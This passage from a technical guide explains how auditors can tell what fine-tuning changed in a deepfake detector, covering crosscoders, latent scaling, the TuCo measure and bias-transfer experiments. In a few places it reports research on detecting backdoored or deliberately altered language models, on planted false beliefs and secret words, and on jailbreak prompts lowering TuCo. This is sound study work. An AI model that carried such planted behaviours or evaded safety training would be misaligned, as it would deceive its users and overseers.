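β(base) = Σ f(xᵢ)(d′·h(xᵢ)) / Σ f(xᵢ)²

Using h′ in place of h gives β(fine-tuned), and the latent-scaling ratio is

ν = β(base) / β(fine-tuned)

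A ratio near 0 means the direction is largely absent from the base model when the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both models.

Imagine a latent labelled "jaw blur" in a crosscoder for a deepfake detector. Its base direction is zero and its fine-tuned direction has length 1, so R is 1 and the label is fine-tuned-only. The auditor measures three frames:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
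|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of the latent, f | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Detector's activation along d′ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Base model's activation along d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

β(fine-tuned) = (1×1 + 2×2 + 2×2) / (1 + 4 + 4) = 9/9 = 1

β(base) = (1×1.5 + 2×1.5 + 2×1.8) / (1 + 4 + 4) = 8.1/9 = 0.9

The ratio is 0.9, which means the jaw-blur direction is nearly as strong in CLIP as in the detector on these frames. The auditor should therefore treat the latent as shared.

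The auditor can find the cause of the wrong label by repeating the calculation separately for the reconstructed part of the activations and for the reconstruction error (leaving the latent itself out of the reconstruction when computing the error). A high ratio for the reconstructed part points to decoupling, because other latents have supplied the feature, while a high ratio for the error points to shrinkage. The ratios are rarely exactly zero because features share dimensions, so even a new direction overlaps slightly with old ones. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to the fine-tuned model if the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and the error ratio is below 0.2.

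### The Gemma experiment and BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version at a middle layer, using crosscoders with 73,728 latents, about 100 of them active at a time. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 latents that appeared to be chat-only. Minder and colleagues count 2,132 of these as falsely labelled because their ν was above 0.6. Few of the remaining 1,044 are clear cases. Only 201 latents had both ratios below 0.4, and only 13 had both below 0.2.

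They then trained a crosscoder with a different way of keeping latents sparse, called BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, it ranks all latent activations by f(‖d‖ + ‖d′‖), keeps the nk largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss no longer penalises the length of a direction, which removes the pressure behind shrinkage. Decoupling now has a cost, because two latents for one feature take up two of the limited places. The improvement was large in every pair of models they tested:

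| Fine-tuned model | L1: labelled fine-tuned-only | L1: false labels | BatchTopK: labelled fine-tuned-only | BatchTopK: false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

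The last two rows are the most relevant to detectors because those models had narrower fine-tuning. Nearly all the L1 labels were false, and BatchTopK gave no latent the label. Fine-tuning may still have added features when no latent gets the label. In the medical model, 13 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.2 but base directions too long for the label. Latent scaling is therefore worth running on latents that the relative norm doesn't pick out.

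BatchTopK also favours shared latents. A shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so it is selected ahead of a latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 in the fine-tuned model alone. Minder and colleagues tried selecting latents separately for each model. This led to more chat-only labels and more decoupling, but did not increase the number of latents that passed the check.

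Wrong labels are a particular problem for studies that count latents. Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used crosscoders to compare a Gemma chat model with a version trained further on preferred answers. They report changes of +151.7% for latents about instruction-following and −68.5% for latents about managing hallucinations. A check such as latent scaling is needed before percentages like these can be treated as effects of fine-tuning.

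To test whether the labels matter for behaviour, Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how much this closed the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Among the top BatchTopK latents, the half with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with higher norms did no better than those with lower ones, but ranking them by latent scaling worked almost as well as BatchTopK.

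Both crosscoders missed a lot. Using all the latents closed 78% of the gap at the start of a response but only 59% over whole responses, where the reconstruction errors had slightly more effect than the reconstructions.

About 40% of the chat-only BatchTopK latents were active mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. In a deepfake detector, the features added by fine-tuning might similarly respond to tight cropping.

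### Later methods

When a crosscoder is trained on a detector's fine-tuning images, features that seem to come from a change in the model may come from the change in data instead. Frames from FaceForensics++ contain many blurred jaws, so a sparse autoencoder trained on them would probably develop a jaw-blur latent even for plain CLIP. Stage-wise diffing separates the two effects by training one sparse autoencoder in stages. The first stage uses the base model and general data. The next might switch to the fine-tuning data, and the last would switch to the fine-tuned model. Latents whose directions change only in the last stage reflect the change in the model. The auditor can also switch the model before the data to see whether the order matters. In language models with backdoors, this method isolated features for the hidden behaviours.

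Difference autoencoders, like the ones Prasanth K trained for his Gemma adapters, don't require sorting latents into shared and exclusive. They learn only from h′(x) − h(x), so anything the same in both models cancels out. But the subtraction also removes how active each feature was in the base model. A feature that rises from 0 to 3 and one that rises from 2 to 5 both leave a difference of 3, although only the first is absent from the base model. A latent in a difference autoencoder is therefore evidence of change, and the auditor must check the base activations to see whether the feature is new.

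In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) address the bias toward shared latents by reserving some latents for each model. In their dedicated-feature crosscoder, a latent reserved for one model can't read from the other model or help to reconstruct it. On artificial data with 2,048 known features, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this crosscoder found more of the exclusive features than a standard one, but usually with more false positives.

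Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and found a latent in Qwen that controls agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. It appeared in all five of their training runs. A latent for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in four, and some narrower political latents appeared in only two or three. They report that most of the latents exclusive to one model don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method for finding candidates that need further testing.

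This design was built to compare models with different architectures, so an auditor should be careful about using it on a detector and its base model. In early trials on base and fine-tuned pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", where latents reserved for one model resemble latents reserved for the other. The relative norm can't reveal this problem, because every latent reserved for the fine-tuned model has a base direction of zero by design. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, adds that the method doesn't determine where a feature came from.

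Narrow fine-tuning creates another difficulty. The changes are often so small that a crosscoder can ignore them and still reconstruct both models well. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, set aside 20% of the latents for shared features and added a loss that only the other 80% can reduce:

L = ‖(h′ − h) − Σ fⱼ(d′ⱼ − dⱼ)‖²

The sum covers only the non-shared latents, so shared ones can't account for the difference. To make the difference larger, the researchers had the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers.

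Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten language models that had been fine-tuned to have known changes, including false beliefs about cakes, harmful advice and a secret word. A method succeeded on a model if it produced a latent whose effect and most strongly activating examples matched the known change. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. The next best method, which forces some latents to have the same direction in the base and fine-tuned models, succeeded on six. The paper credits two plain BatchTopK crosscoders with four successes each, but lists five for one of them.

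These results are promising, but Kassem and colleagues knew what each model had learned when they judged success. They also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training by default, though they report similar results without it. To test for false alarms, they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every non-shared latent had nearly equal directions in the two copies, as it should. This test is easy because identical models produce identical activations on the same input. A control fine-tune would be a harder test because its activations differ from the base model's.

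Kassem and colleagues also used a language model to infer the aim of the fine-tuning from steered answers and the examples that most activated the latents. This method did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens on three of the four kinds of fine-tuning and worse on the fourth. Averaging activations is simpler if an auditor only wants to know the subject of the fine-tuning, but a crosscoder is more useful for finding separate features to test.

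### Testing a latent by steering

A latent can be new and easy to label without affecting the output. To test its effect, researchers steer the model by adding the latent's direction to the activations:

h′ → h′ + αmd′

Here m is the highest activation recorded for the latent, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the activations the other way. Minder and colleagues steered the Gemma chat model as it processed the question "How do I make cheese?" Steering with a latent for harmful requests produced a statement that the model couldn't give instructions for making cheese at home. A latent for stereotypes produced a warning about harmful stereotypes, but only at five times the normal maximum. Both responses then discussed how to make cheese.

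Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the model relies on it for ordinary inputs, especially when α is large. The auditor should also subtract the latent's normal contribution, fd′, on inputs where it is active and see whether the behaviour weakens. This is easy to measure in a detector because its output is a score. If subtracting a latent that responds to make-up lowers the "fake" score of a genuine newsreader clip from 0.8 to 0.3, and subtracting random vectors of the same length hardly changes it, the detector probably uses that latent for this clip.

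Steering the base model can show whether fine-tuning added a feature or made an existing one more active. One base model correctly rejected the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but endorsed it after Kassem and colleagues added the cake latent. Latents for harmful advice also made base models give harmful advice. The later layers of these base models could already turn the added direction into the behaviour, so fine-tuning didn't have to create that ability.

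The result was less clear for a model that had acquired a preference for cats. Steering its base model made it express affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants. The base model may have had a broad feature that fine-tuning made more specific, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

Even after all these tests, it can be hard to tell a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation of crosscoders, because the architecture cannot distinguish the two.

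### Using these tools on a detector

None of the experiments above used an image or speech detector. The closest in subject is *Crosscoder Analysis of Circuit-Aware LoRA*, which Hayula AI Lab self-published. It applies a difference autoencoder to two Qwen language models fine-tuned for the security domain, and reports that a modified form of LoRA changed 3.2 times fewer features than standard LoRA for the same task performance. A model trained on security material isn't necessarily a detector, so this is weak evidence about how the tools would work on one.

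The mathematics applies to CLIP unchanged, since the base encoder and the detector produce activations of the same size for the same patches. Collecting enough data may be harder. Kassem and colleagues trained on about 200 million tokens. CLIP produces 257 activations per image at each layer, so the 22,352 training frames of Yermakov and colleagues would give only 5.7 million. Matching 200 million would take about 780,000 images, and an auditor might need more because neighbouring patches are so similar. Most could be general photographs, but the collection should also include faces from sources other than FaceForensics++.

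A detector with a frozen encoder doesn't need a crosscoder, because fine-tuning changed only the classifier.

### Checklist for "fine-tuning added this feature"

1. **Correct base.** The comparison uses the model from just before the fine-tuning in question, with the same inputs and the same layer.
2. **Low scaling ratios.** The reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and the error ratio is below 0.2, measured on images that the crosscoder didn't see in training. The audit report gives both numbers.
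3. **Repeatable.** A second crosscoder with a different random seed produces a latent with a similar direction and similar activating images.
4. **Tested label.** The label predicts which new images activate the latent, including near misses such as a face with soft lighting but no make-up.
5. **Not readable from the base model.** A linear probe on the base activations can't predict the same property. If it can, the information was already there, and "fine-tuning changed how the model represents this property" is a safer claim.
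6. **Effect on the verdict.** Removing the latent changes the detector's score on relevant clips by more than removing random directions of the same length.
7. **No ready-made effect in the base model.** The auditor adds the direction to the base encoder and scores the result with a linear probe trained on real and fake faces. If the "fake" score rises as it does in the detector, the later pre-trained layers could already use the direction, and "fine-tuning made this feature more active" may be the better description.
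8. **Absent from the control.** If the claim is that the real and fake labels caused the change, the latent doesn't appear in a control fine-tune on the same frames with unrelated labels.

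## Measuring the share of fine-tuning in a single decision

Auditors can use a crosscoder to search thousands of inputs for features that fine-tuning added, but they often have to explain one verdict on one clip. Tuning Contribution (TuCo) is a number between 0 and 1 that compares how much fine-tuning and pre-training each added to a model's internal state for a single input. *TuCo* introduced this measure for language models. To calculate it, an auditor needs the weights of both the detector and its base model but doesn't have to train anything. The calculation takes about as much compute as running the model twice, but interpreting the result is much harder.

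### Splitting the output of each layer

Every transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an auditor can split each addition into two parts:

1. Run the fine-tuned model up to a given layer and record the residual stream, h.
2. Pass h through the base model's version of that layer. The output is the pre-training component, PTC.
3. Pass the same h through the fine-tuned layer and subtract PTC from the output. The difference is the fine-tuning component, FTC.
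4. Add both components to h and repeat the steps at the next layer.

In symbols, the fine-tuned model's residual stream after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + PTC(ℓ) + FTC(ℓ)

The components add up to the fine-tuned layer's output, so this procedure reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly. After the last layer, the auditor sums each component over all the layers and compares the sizes of the two sums:

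TuCo = ‖ΣFTC‖ / (‖ΣPTC‖ + ‖ΣFTC‖)

The size of a vector here is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. In a language model, the sums cover only the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the next word from that token. A CLIP detector would use the classification token instead. The split works for any kind of fine-tuning, including training only a detector's layer normalisations, because it uses the layers' outputs rather than the changes in their weights.

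For example, take a model with two layers and a residual stream of two numbers, (a, b). Each base layer adds (a + b, 0). Fine-tuning changed both layers so that they add (a + b, a) instead. For an input of (1, 0), the calculation is:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model's state before the layer | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | |
| Output of the fine-tuned layer | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (4, 3) |
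| Output of the base layer (PTC) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Difference (FTC) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 3) |

TuCo is 3 / (4 + 3) = 3/7, or about 0.43.

### The bound behind the formula

The formula comes from a limit on how far apart the final states of the two models can be. Suppose that the auditor computes the ratio after every layer, using the sums up to that point, and calls the largest value β. If M is the largest possible size of a base layer's output, and B limits how fast that output can change as the layer's input changes, then for a model with L layers

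‖h_tuned − h_base‖ ≤ L · M · (1 + B)^L · β / (1 − β)

If the fine-tuning component stays small enough compared with the pre-training component throughout, the two models' final states must be similar. But the limit on their difference can be very loose. With L = 24 layers, as in CLIP's image encoder, and B = 1, the factor (1 + B)^L is about 16.8 million.

The bound also uses β, whereas TuCo is the ratio after the last layer only. *TuCo* makes this change so that the contributions of pre-training and fine-tuning add up to 1. In its example, the fine-tuning component adds a vector and then subtracts half of it, and the pre-training component then does the same. The two sums are equal, so TuCo is 0.5. But β is 1, because pre-training had added nothing after the first layer, and the bound becomes infinite. A low TuCo therefore doesn't guarantee that the base model would have ended in a similar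 state.

### Scaling the fine-tuning component

The same split allows an experiment. At every layer, the researcher multiplies the fine-tuning component by a number α:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + PTC(ℓ) + αFTC(ℓ)

Setting α to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 removes the changes fine-tuning made to its layers. *TuCo* tested seven values between 0.75 and 1.25 on nine open language models with up to 13 billion weights. It used 23 sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about beliefs and personality, choosing α on four-fifths of each set and measuring its effect on the rest. When α was chosen to increase a model's agreement with the statements, agreement rose by an average of about 1.5 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, which shows that the component affects behaviour.

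Increasing the component by 25% in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. The researchers take this as a sign that the fine-tuning data strongly represented those beliefs. But pre-trained layers also process whatever the component adds, so the beliefs may have come from pre-training, with fine-tuning only making the model more likely to state them.

Goodfire's *model diff amplification* instead scales the difference between the two models' output scores, much like the adversarial decoding described earlier. It therefore doesn't show where in the network the difference arose.

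### Results on language models

If TuCo measures what it is supposed to, it should be higher on inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data. *TuCo* tests this by comparing excerpts from web pages, which resemble pre-training data, with conversations from a dataset for training chat assistants. In eight of nine models, a randomly chosen conversation had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen web excerpt at least 89% of the time. In the ninth, Zephyr Gemma, the figure was 63%.

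They also report that three kinds of prompts designed to get around safety training lowered TuCo in the seven open models they evaluated. Some detailed comparisons are less consistent. In all seven models, the same requests usually had a higher TuCo in English than in two languages that are rare on the web, but when they replaced English with Japanese, the order reversed in two of the models.

Their best-known result is an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 for predicting when safety training fails in Llama 2 13B. This means that a prompt on which safety training failed had a lower TuCo than a prompt from the comparison group 87% of the time. However, the comparison group included harmless prompts as well as harmful ones that the model refused. Some of the 0.87 may therefore come from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, which is much easier to detect. A stricter test would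 compare failures with refusals on the same kind of harmful prompt.

The figure also varied between models, from 0.94 for Gemma 7B to 0.66 for the larger of two Vicuna models and 0.51 for Llama 3 8B, where failures were very rare. The researchers stress that they intend TuCo for analysis, not for catching such prompts.

### Sixteen vision-language models

Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, used TuCo on models closer to image detectors. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that accepts images and text, to classify photographs of food, birds, dogs or aircraft. Each training set had ten classes with many photographs and ten with very few. Fine-tuning on such uneven data can make the model worse at recognising the rare classes than before.

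The prompts included short descriptions of the classes. Surprisingly, the models recognised rare classes better on average when Ben Baruch and colleagues replaced the training prompt with another descriptive one. They suspected that the training prompt makes a model rely more on what fine-tuning added. To test this, they trained four models per dataset on the four datasets, using a different prompt for each of the four, and computed TuCo for every model with its own training prompt and with six others.

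In all 16 models, the average TuCo was lower with the other prompts than with the training prompt, which had the highest value of the seven in 13 models. But the differences were tiny, and all the values were low. The researchers also scaled the fine-tuning component down to zero, further than in the original experiments. In the table, recall is the share of photographs of rare classes that the models identified correctly with their training prompts.

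| | Food | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs per common class | 750 | 60 |
| Training photographs per rare class | 5 | 2 |
| TuCo with the training prompt | 0.052 to 0.055 | 0.019 to 0.020 |
| Average drop in TuCo with other prompts | 0.0010 to 0.0016 | 0.0003 to 0.0007 |
| Recall with the full fine-tuning component | 67.9% | 34.3% |
| Recall with the component removed | 89.2% | 77.7% |

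Removing the fine-tuning component more than doubled the aircraft models' recall on rare classes, although TuCo read as a percentage would put fine-tuning's share of their behavior at about 2%. Removing it also improved their recall by twice as many percentage points as it did for the food models, whose TuCo was more than twice as high.

These results show clearly that fine-tuning caused most of the poor performance on rare classes. The evidence that prompts matter because they change TuCo is weaker. Ben Baruch and colleagues point out that the advantage of other prompts disappeared on the food and aircraft datasets when they removed the fine-tuning component. But this would probably happen under any explanation, because a model without its fine-tuned layers retains almost no information about which prompt it was trained with. TuCo also fell by a similar amount on the common classes, where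 changing the prompt didn't improve recall, so a lower TuCo doesn't by itself indicate that the model will classify an image better.

All 16 models have the same base and a frozen image encoder, and the researchers measured TuCo only in the part that processes language. A CLIP detector with an adapted image encoder could behave differently.

### Why TuCo is not a percentage of responsibility

The two-layer example shows several reasons not to read the measure as "a simple percentage" of how much the fine-tuning data shaped a response, which is how a plain-language summary of *TuCo* describes it.

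The pre-training component differs from what the base model would have done alone. The base model would go from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and then to (4, 0), adding 3 to the first number. The pre-training component adds 4, because the second base layer also reads the 1 that fine-tuning put in the second number. The difference of 1 comes from an interaction between pre-training and fine-tuning, and TuCo counts all of it as pre-training.

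Scaling the fine-tuning component by a factor α reveals the missing effect. For any α, the model ends at (4 + α, 3α), so removing the component (α = 0) lowers the first number from 5 to 4. The summed fine-tuning component, (0, 3), does not reflect this change because its first number is 0.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose fine-tuning instead made the first layer add an extra (0, 1) and the second an extra (0, −1). The sum is zero, so TuCo is zero. But the second base layer receives the extra 1 as input, so the model ends at (5, 0) instead of (4, 0). If the classifier labels an image fake whenever the first number is above 4.5, fine-tuning has changed the label from genuine to fake even though TuCo is zero.

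A component can also be large in directions that don't affect the classifier's verdict, or small in the one direction that decides it. TuCo doesn't account for signs either. If the summed components were (4, 0) for pre-training and (−3, 0) for fine-tuning, the result would still be 3/7, although fine-tuning would now oppose pre-training.

An auditor can avoid this problem by applying the classifier's weights to each component, which gives a signed contribution to the "fake" score. In CLIP, the auditor would first apply the final layer normalisation, using its scale for that image. With weights of (1, 0), the original example gives 4 for pre-training and 0 for fine-tuning. These values reflect the verdict more closely, but the 4 still includes the interaction.

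TuCo also leaves out every change outside the layers, including changes to the classifier and the final normalisation. TuCo is therefore zero for every image in a detector with a frozen encoder.

### Comparing final states instead

*TuCo* also defines OutputCo, which compares the final states of the two models when each is run separately. It is the size of the difference between those states, divided by that size plus the size of the base model's final state. The two measures can disagree. For example, a base model that starts at 0, adds 1 in its first layer and doubles the result in its second ends at 2. If fine-tuning makes the first layer add 2 and the second add nothing, the fine-tuned model also ends at 2, so OutputCo is zero. But applied to the fine-tuned model's states, the base layers would add 1 and 2, so these are the pre-training components, and the fine-tuning components are 1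 and −2. The components sum to 3 and −1, so TuCo is 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.25.

TuCo and OutputCo can also move in opposite directions in a real model. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B a series of questions beginning "Could you tell me", each answered "No", and then another harmless question. As they added examples, TuCo rose at first while OutputCo fell. They interpret this as growing activity inside the model that no longer changes its answer. OutputCo may also have fallen because the base model continues the pattern of "No" answers too, which would bring the two models' final states closer together.

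Comparing outputs is the more direct way for an auditor to check whether fine-tuning changed the verdict, provided that the base encoder has a suitable classifier. TuCo is more useful for finding inputs that the fine-tuned layers process unusually.

### Using TuCo on a detector

A TuCo of 0.2 for one clip means little, because the typical value depends on the model, the training and the kind of input. An auditor can learn more by comparing groups of clips, such as clips of genuine newsreaders with and without heavy make-up. The report should give the spread within each group as well as the average. If a detector scores 32 frames per video, the auditor can average TuCo over those frames, so that the frames don't count as independent examples.

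The groups should otherwise be as similar as possible. If the clips with make-up come mostly from television studios, a difference in TuCo could reflect the lighting. The comparison is cleaner for properties that the auditor can change directly. To study compression, for example, the auditor can compress the same clips more strongly and measure how TuCo changes for each one.

The head-turn control described earlier can show whether the real and fake labels caused a difference. The auditor needs this control because narrow training can shift activations even on unrelated inputs, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found in language models. Suppose the detector's average TuCo is 0.20 for faces with make-up and 0.15 for faces without, while the control's averages are 0.19 and 0.14. The gap is 0.05 in both models, so learning to separate real faces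 from fake ones probably didn't cause it. If the control's averages were both 0.14, the labels would be a much more likely cause.

The auditor should then test whether the difference affects the verdict by scaling the fine-tuning component on the clips the detector got wrong. If reducing α from 1 to 0.75 lowers the "fake" score of genuine clips with make-up but hardly changes it for other genuine clips, the adapted layers probably contribute to the error. As a check, the auditor can replace the change at each layer with a random vector of the same length. The auditor should treat results near α = 0 with more caution, because the detector's classifier may not work with the base model's features.

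## Tracing a bias to the pre-training or the fine-tuning data

If scaling down the fine-tuned layers reduces false alarms on faces with make-up, those layers contribute to the error. An auditor still doesn't know which training images caused it, and the developer needs this information because most repairs to a detector are changes to its data. The most direct test is to change the data, retrain and compare. When retraining takes too much compute, an auditor can try to estimate from the weights how much individual training examples affected a decision.

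### Crossing clean and biased data

Suppose a developer has two versions of the pre-training data and two of the fine-tuning data. In the biased versions, heavy make-up tends to go with altered pictures, and in the clean versions it doesn't. The developer trains a detector on each of the four combinations and measures how much more often it calls genuine faces fake when they wear heavy make-up. The gaps below, in percentage points, are invented:

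| | Clean fine-tuning data | Biased fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pre-training data | 2 | 10 |
| Biased pre-training data | 8 | 22 |

Biased pre-training alone adds 6 points to the original 2-point gap, and biased fine-tuning alone adds 8. If the effects were additive, the detector with both biases would have a gap of 16 points. Its gap is 22, and the extra 6 points are the interaction described earlier, now measured between datasets. This interaction could arise if the biased pre-training gave the encoder a strong make-up feature and the biased fine-tuning taught the classifier to use it.

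Cleaning the fine-tuning data of the 22-point detector would remove 14 points, and cleaning the pre-training data instead would remove 12. These add up to 26, more than the 20 points that both repairs together would remove, because each repair alone removes the interaction, which the sum counts twice. So it is sound to claim that clean fine-tuning data would remove 14 of the 22 points, but not that fine-tuning caused 64% of the bias.

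The interaction also depends on whether the effects are expected to add or multiply. In the example, biased pre-training multiplies the gap by 4 and biased fine-tuning multiplies it by 5. If the effects multiplied, the gap with both would be 40, but it is only 22. An audit report should therefore give all four gaps, each averaged over several training runs because the interaction combines the noise of all four. If each gap varies by about 2 points between runs, the interaction varies by about 4.

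Outsiders can't run this experiment on CLIP because OpenAI hasn't released the pre-training images. Researchers have instead used smaller models or varied the data in only one stage.

### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and pre-trained a small convolutional network on the result. They then fine-tuned it on other datasets, none of which contained the square. To measure the bias, they added the square to test images that the model had classified correctly and counted how many it then misclassified. Models pre-trained on the altered images made more of these errors than models pre-trained on clean ones. The effect was larger when the researchers retrained only the last layer, but full fine-tuning didn't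 eliminate it.

A linear classifier shows why a bias can survive. Each training example x changes the weights w by a multiple of x itself, since the gradient is

(σ(w·x) − y)x

where y is the correct label and σ(w·x) is the predicted probability. Let the first entry of x measure the yellow square. If that entry is zero in every fine-tuning image, the first weight never changes. Pre-training might leave the weights at (3, 1) and fine-tuning might move them to (3, 2.5), and the 3 will still take effect whenever a square appears.

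Salman and colleagues also added the square to fine-tuning images at random, so that it predicted nothing. This corrected the bias when they trained all the weights, but only partly corrected it when they trained just the last layer.

Biases without a planted square behaved similarly. One network learned to classify faces as old or young from celebrity photographs in which most of the men were old and most of the women were young. The researchers then fine-tuned it on equal numbers of old and young women, with no men, and it still tended to classify men as old. Adding men to the fine-tuning set while keeping it balanced by age did not remove the bias when the encoder was frozen.

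Unmodified ImageNet also passes on biases. A yellow circle makes models trained on ImageNet more likely to predict "tennis ball". After these models were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with no tennis-ball class, overlaying yellow circles still shifted their predictions. Models trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch were not sensitive to the circles.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, came closer to the four-way design by varying both stages. They pre-trained one network to classify gender and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They fine-tuned each on 1,024 celebrity photographs to detect another attribute, such as earrings, and compared the false positive rates for women and men. For 4 of the 11 attributes, the network pre-trained on gender had a larger gap between the two rates than any control.

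They then selected fine-tuning images to vary how strongly each attribute correlated with gender. The biased pre-training mattered more when this correlation was stronger, which is evidence that the two datasets interact. It mattered less with more fine-tuning images. Using the gender network instead of a control stopped making a difference at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

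In the same study, changing the balance of the fine-tuning data reduced the bias. In one fine-tuning set, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. After fine-tuning on this set, MoCo, a publicly available pre-trained network, had a false positive rate 0.46 higher for men than for women. Raising the women's share to 30% cut the gap to 0.27, while the area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.88. At 40%, the gap was 0.05 and the area fell slightly, to 0.85. Reweighting the existing images, without collecting new ones, also reduced the gap, but by less.

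This is good evidence that the repair works, but it does little to show where the bias came from. The original fine-tuning set was unbalanced, so it may have caused much of the 0.46. Even a bias due entirely to pre-training might shrink when the fine-tuning data changes.

An inherited cue can also be easy to miss. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 images, some of which had a small box whose position indicated the correct class. They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 images without boxes. The table gives accuracies, in per cent, for networks originally trained with boxes in 60% of the images. For the last column, the researchers replaced the photograph but kept the box, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the class the box indicated. A network that did not use the box would score about 10 in that column.

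| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Photograph replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| All weights, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

The first column corresponds to an ordinary test on clean images, and nothing there looks wrong. In the other columns, the first three networks still follow the box. The last method, from Lubana and colleagues, pushes the network away from its old solution and trains it to represent images similarly with or without the box. It works well here, but the developer has to know the cue and have examples of it. A large learning rate also broke the reliance on the box, but it would probably damage useful pre-trained features too.

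### Why the results seem to disagree

Salman and colleagues found that biases can survive careful fine-tuning, while Wang and Russakovsky found that modest changes to the fine-tuning data correct much of the bias. They think the difference is probably due to frozen layers in the earlier work, since they trained every weight. Frozen layers can't be the whole explanation, because several of the biases in the earlier work survived full fine-tuning, and in the table above, the network with only its last layer retrained followed the box less than the fully fine-tuned ones did.

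The results are easier to reconcile when grouped by whether the fine-tuning data contained the cue. When the cue was absent, as with the boxes and the women-only photographs, fine-tuning did not penalise the network for relying on it. When the cue was present but predicted the label poorly, fine-tuning removed much of the bias if all the weights could change, but a frozen encoder limited the improvement.

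If a deepfake detector is fine-tuned on FaceForensics++, any bias it inherits from pre-training is therefore likely to involve things that rarely appear in that dataset. Surgical masks are a possible example. If CLIP's pre-training produced a feature for masks that the classifier treats as a sign of a fake, fine-tuning on unmasked faces would do little to correct this.

### What 2025 and 2026 added

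Later work has moved to foundation models, mostly for language. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) comes closest to the four-way design. It swaps instruction datasets between base models and scores the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. The paper concludes that biases come mainly from pre-training and that instruction tuning adjusts them only slightly. But base models usually differ in architecture and training recipe as well as in data, so this is stronger evidence for the influence of the base model than for that of its pre-training data.

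Biases also carry over when developers adapt a model by prompting alone, which leaves the weights unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.94 between gender bias before and after prompting, on a task where the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. None of the prompts tested for reducing bias worked consistently.

In contrast, *From Global to Local* (2025) compares many CLIP models and finds that their ranking on bias before adaptation does not reliably predict their ranking afterwards. It attributes this to different CLIP models converging to the same representation when developers adapt them to the same language model. Inherited biases may matter more in a detector with a two-class classifier, because it has no language model to converge towards, and Yermakov and colleagues' best CLIP detector changes only 0.03% of the weights. *From Global to Local*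 also finds that bias varies between regions of CLIP's embedding space, so an auditor should measure the base model's bias on faces like those the detector will see.

Pre-training doesn't always increase a bias. In *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025), ImageNet pre-training taught models to rely somewhat on where objects appear in an image, but after fine-tuning they relied on position slightly less than models trained from scratch.

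Vision is still less studied than language. The review *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) names only Salman and colleagues as an exception to the focus on language, though it omits Wang and Russakovsky.

### Following a decision back to single examples

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one example were missing from the training data. For a model trained in a single stage, the influence of a training example z on the output for an input x is, apart from sign and scale,

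I(z, x) = ∇m(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

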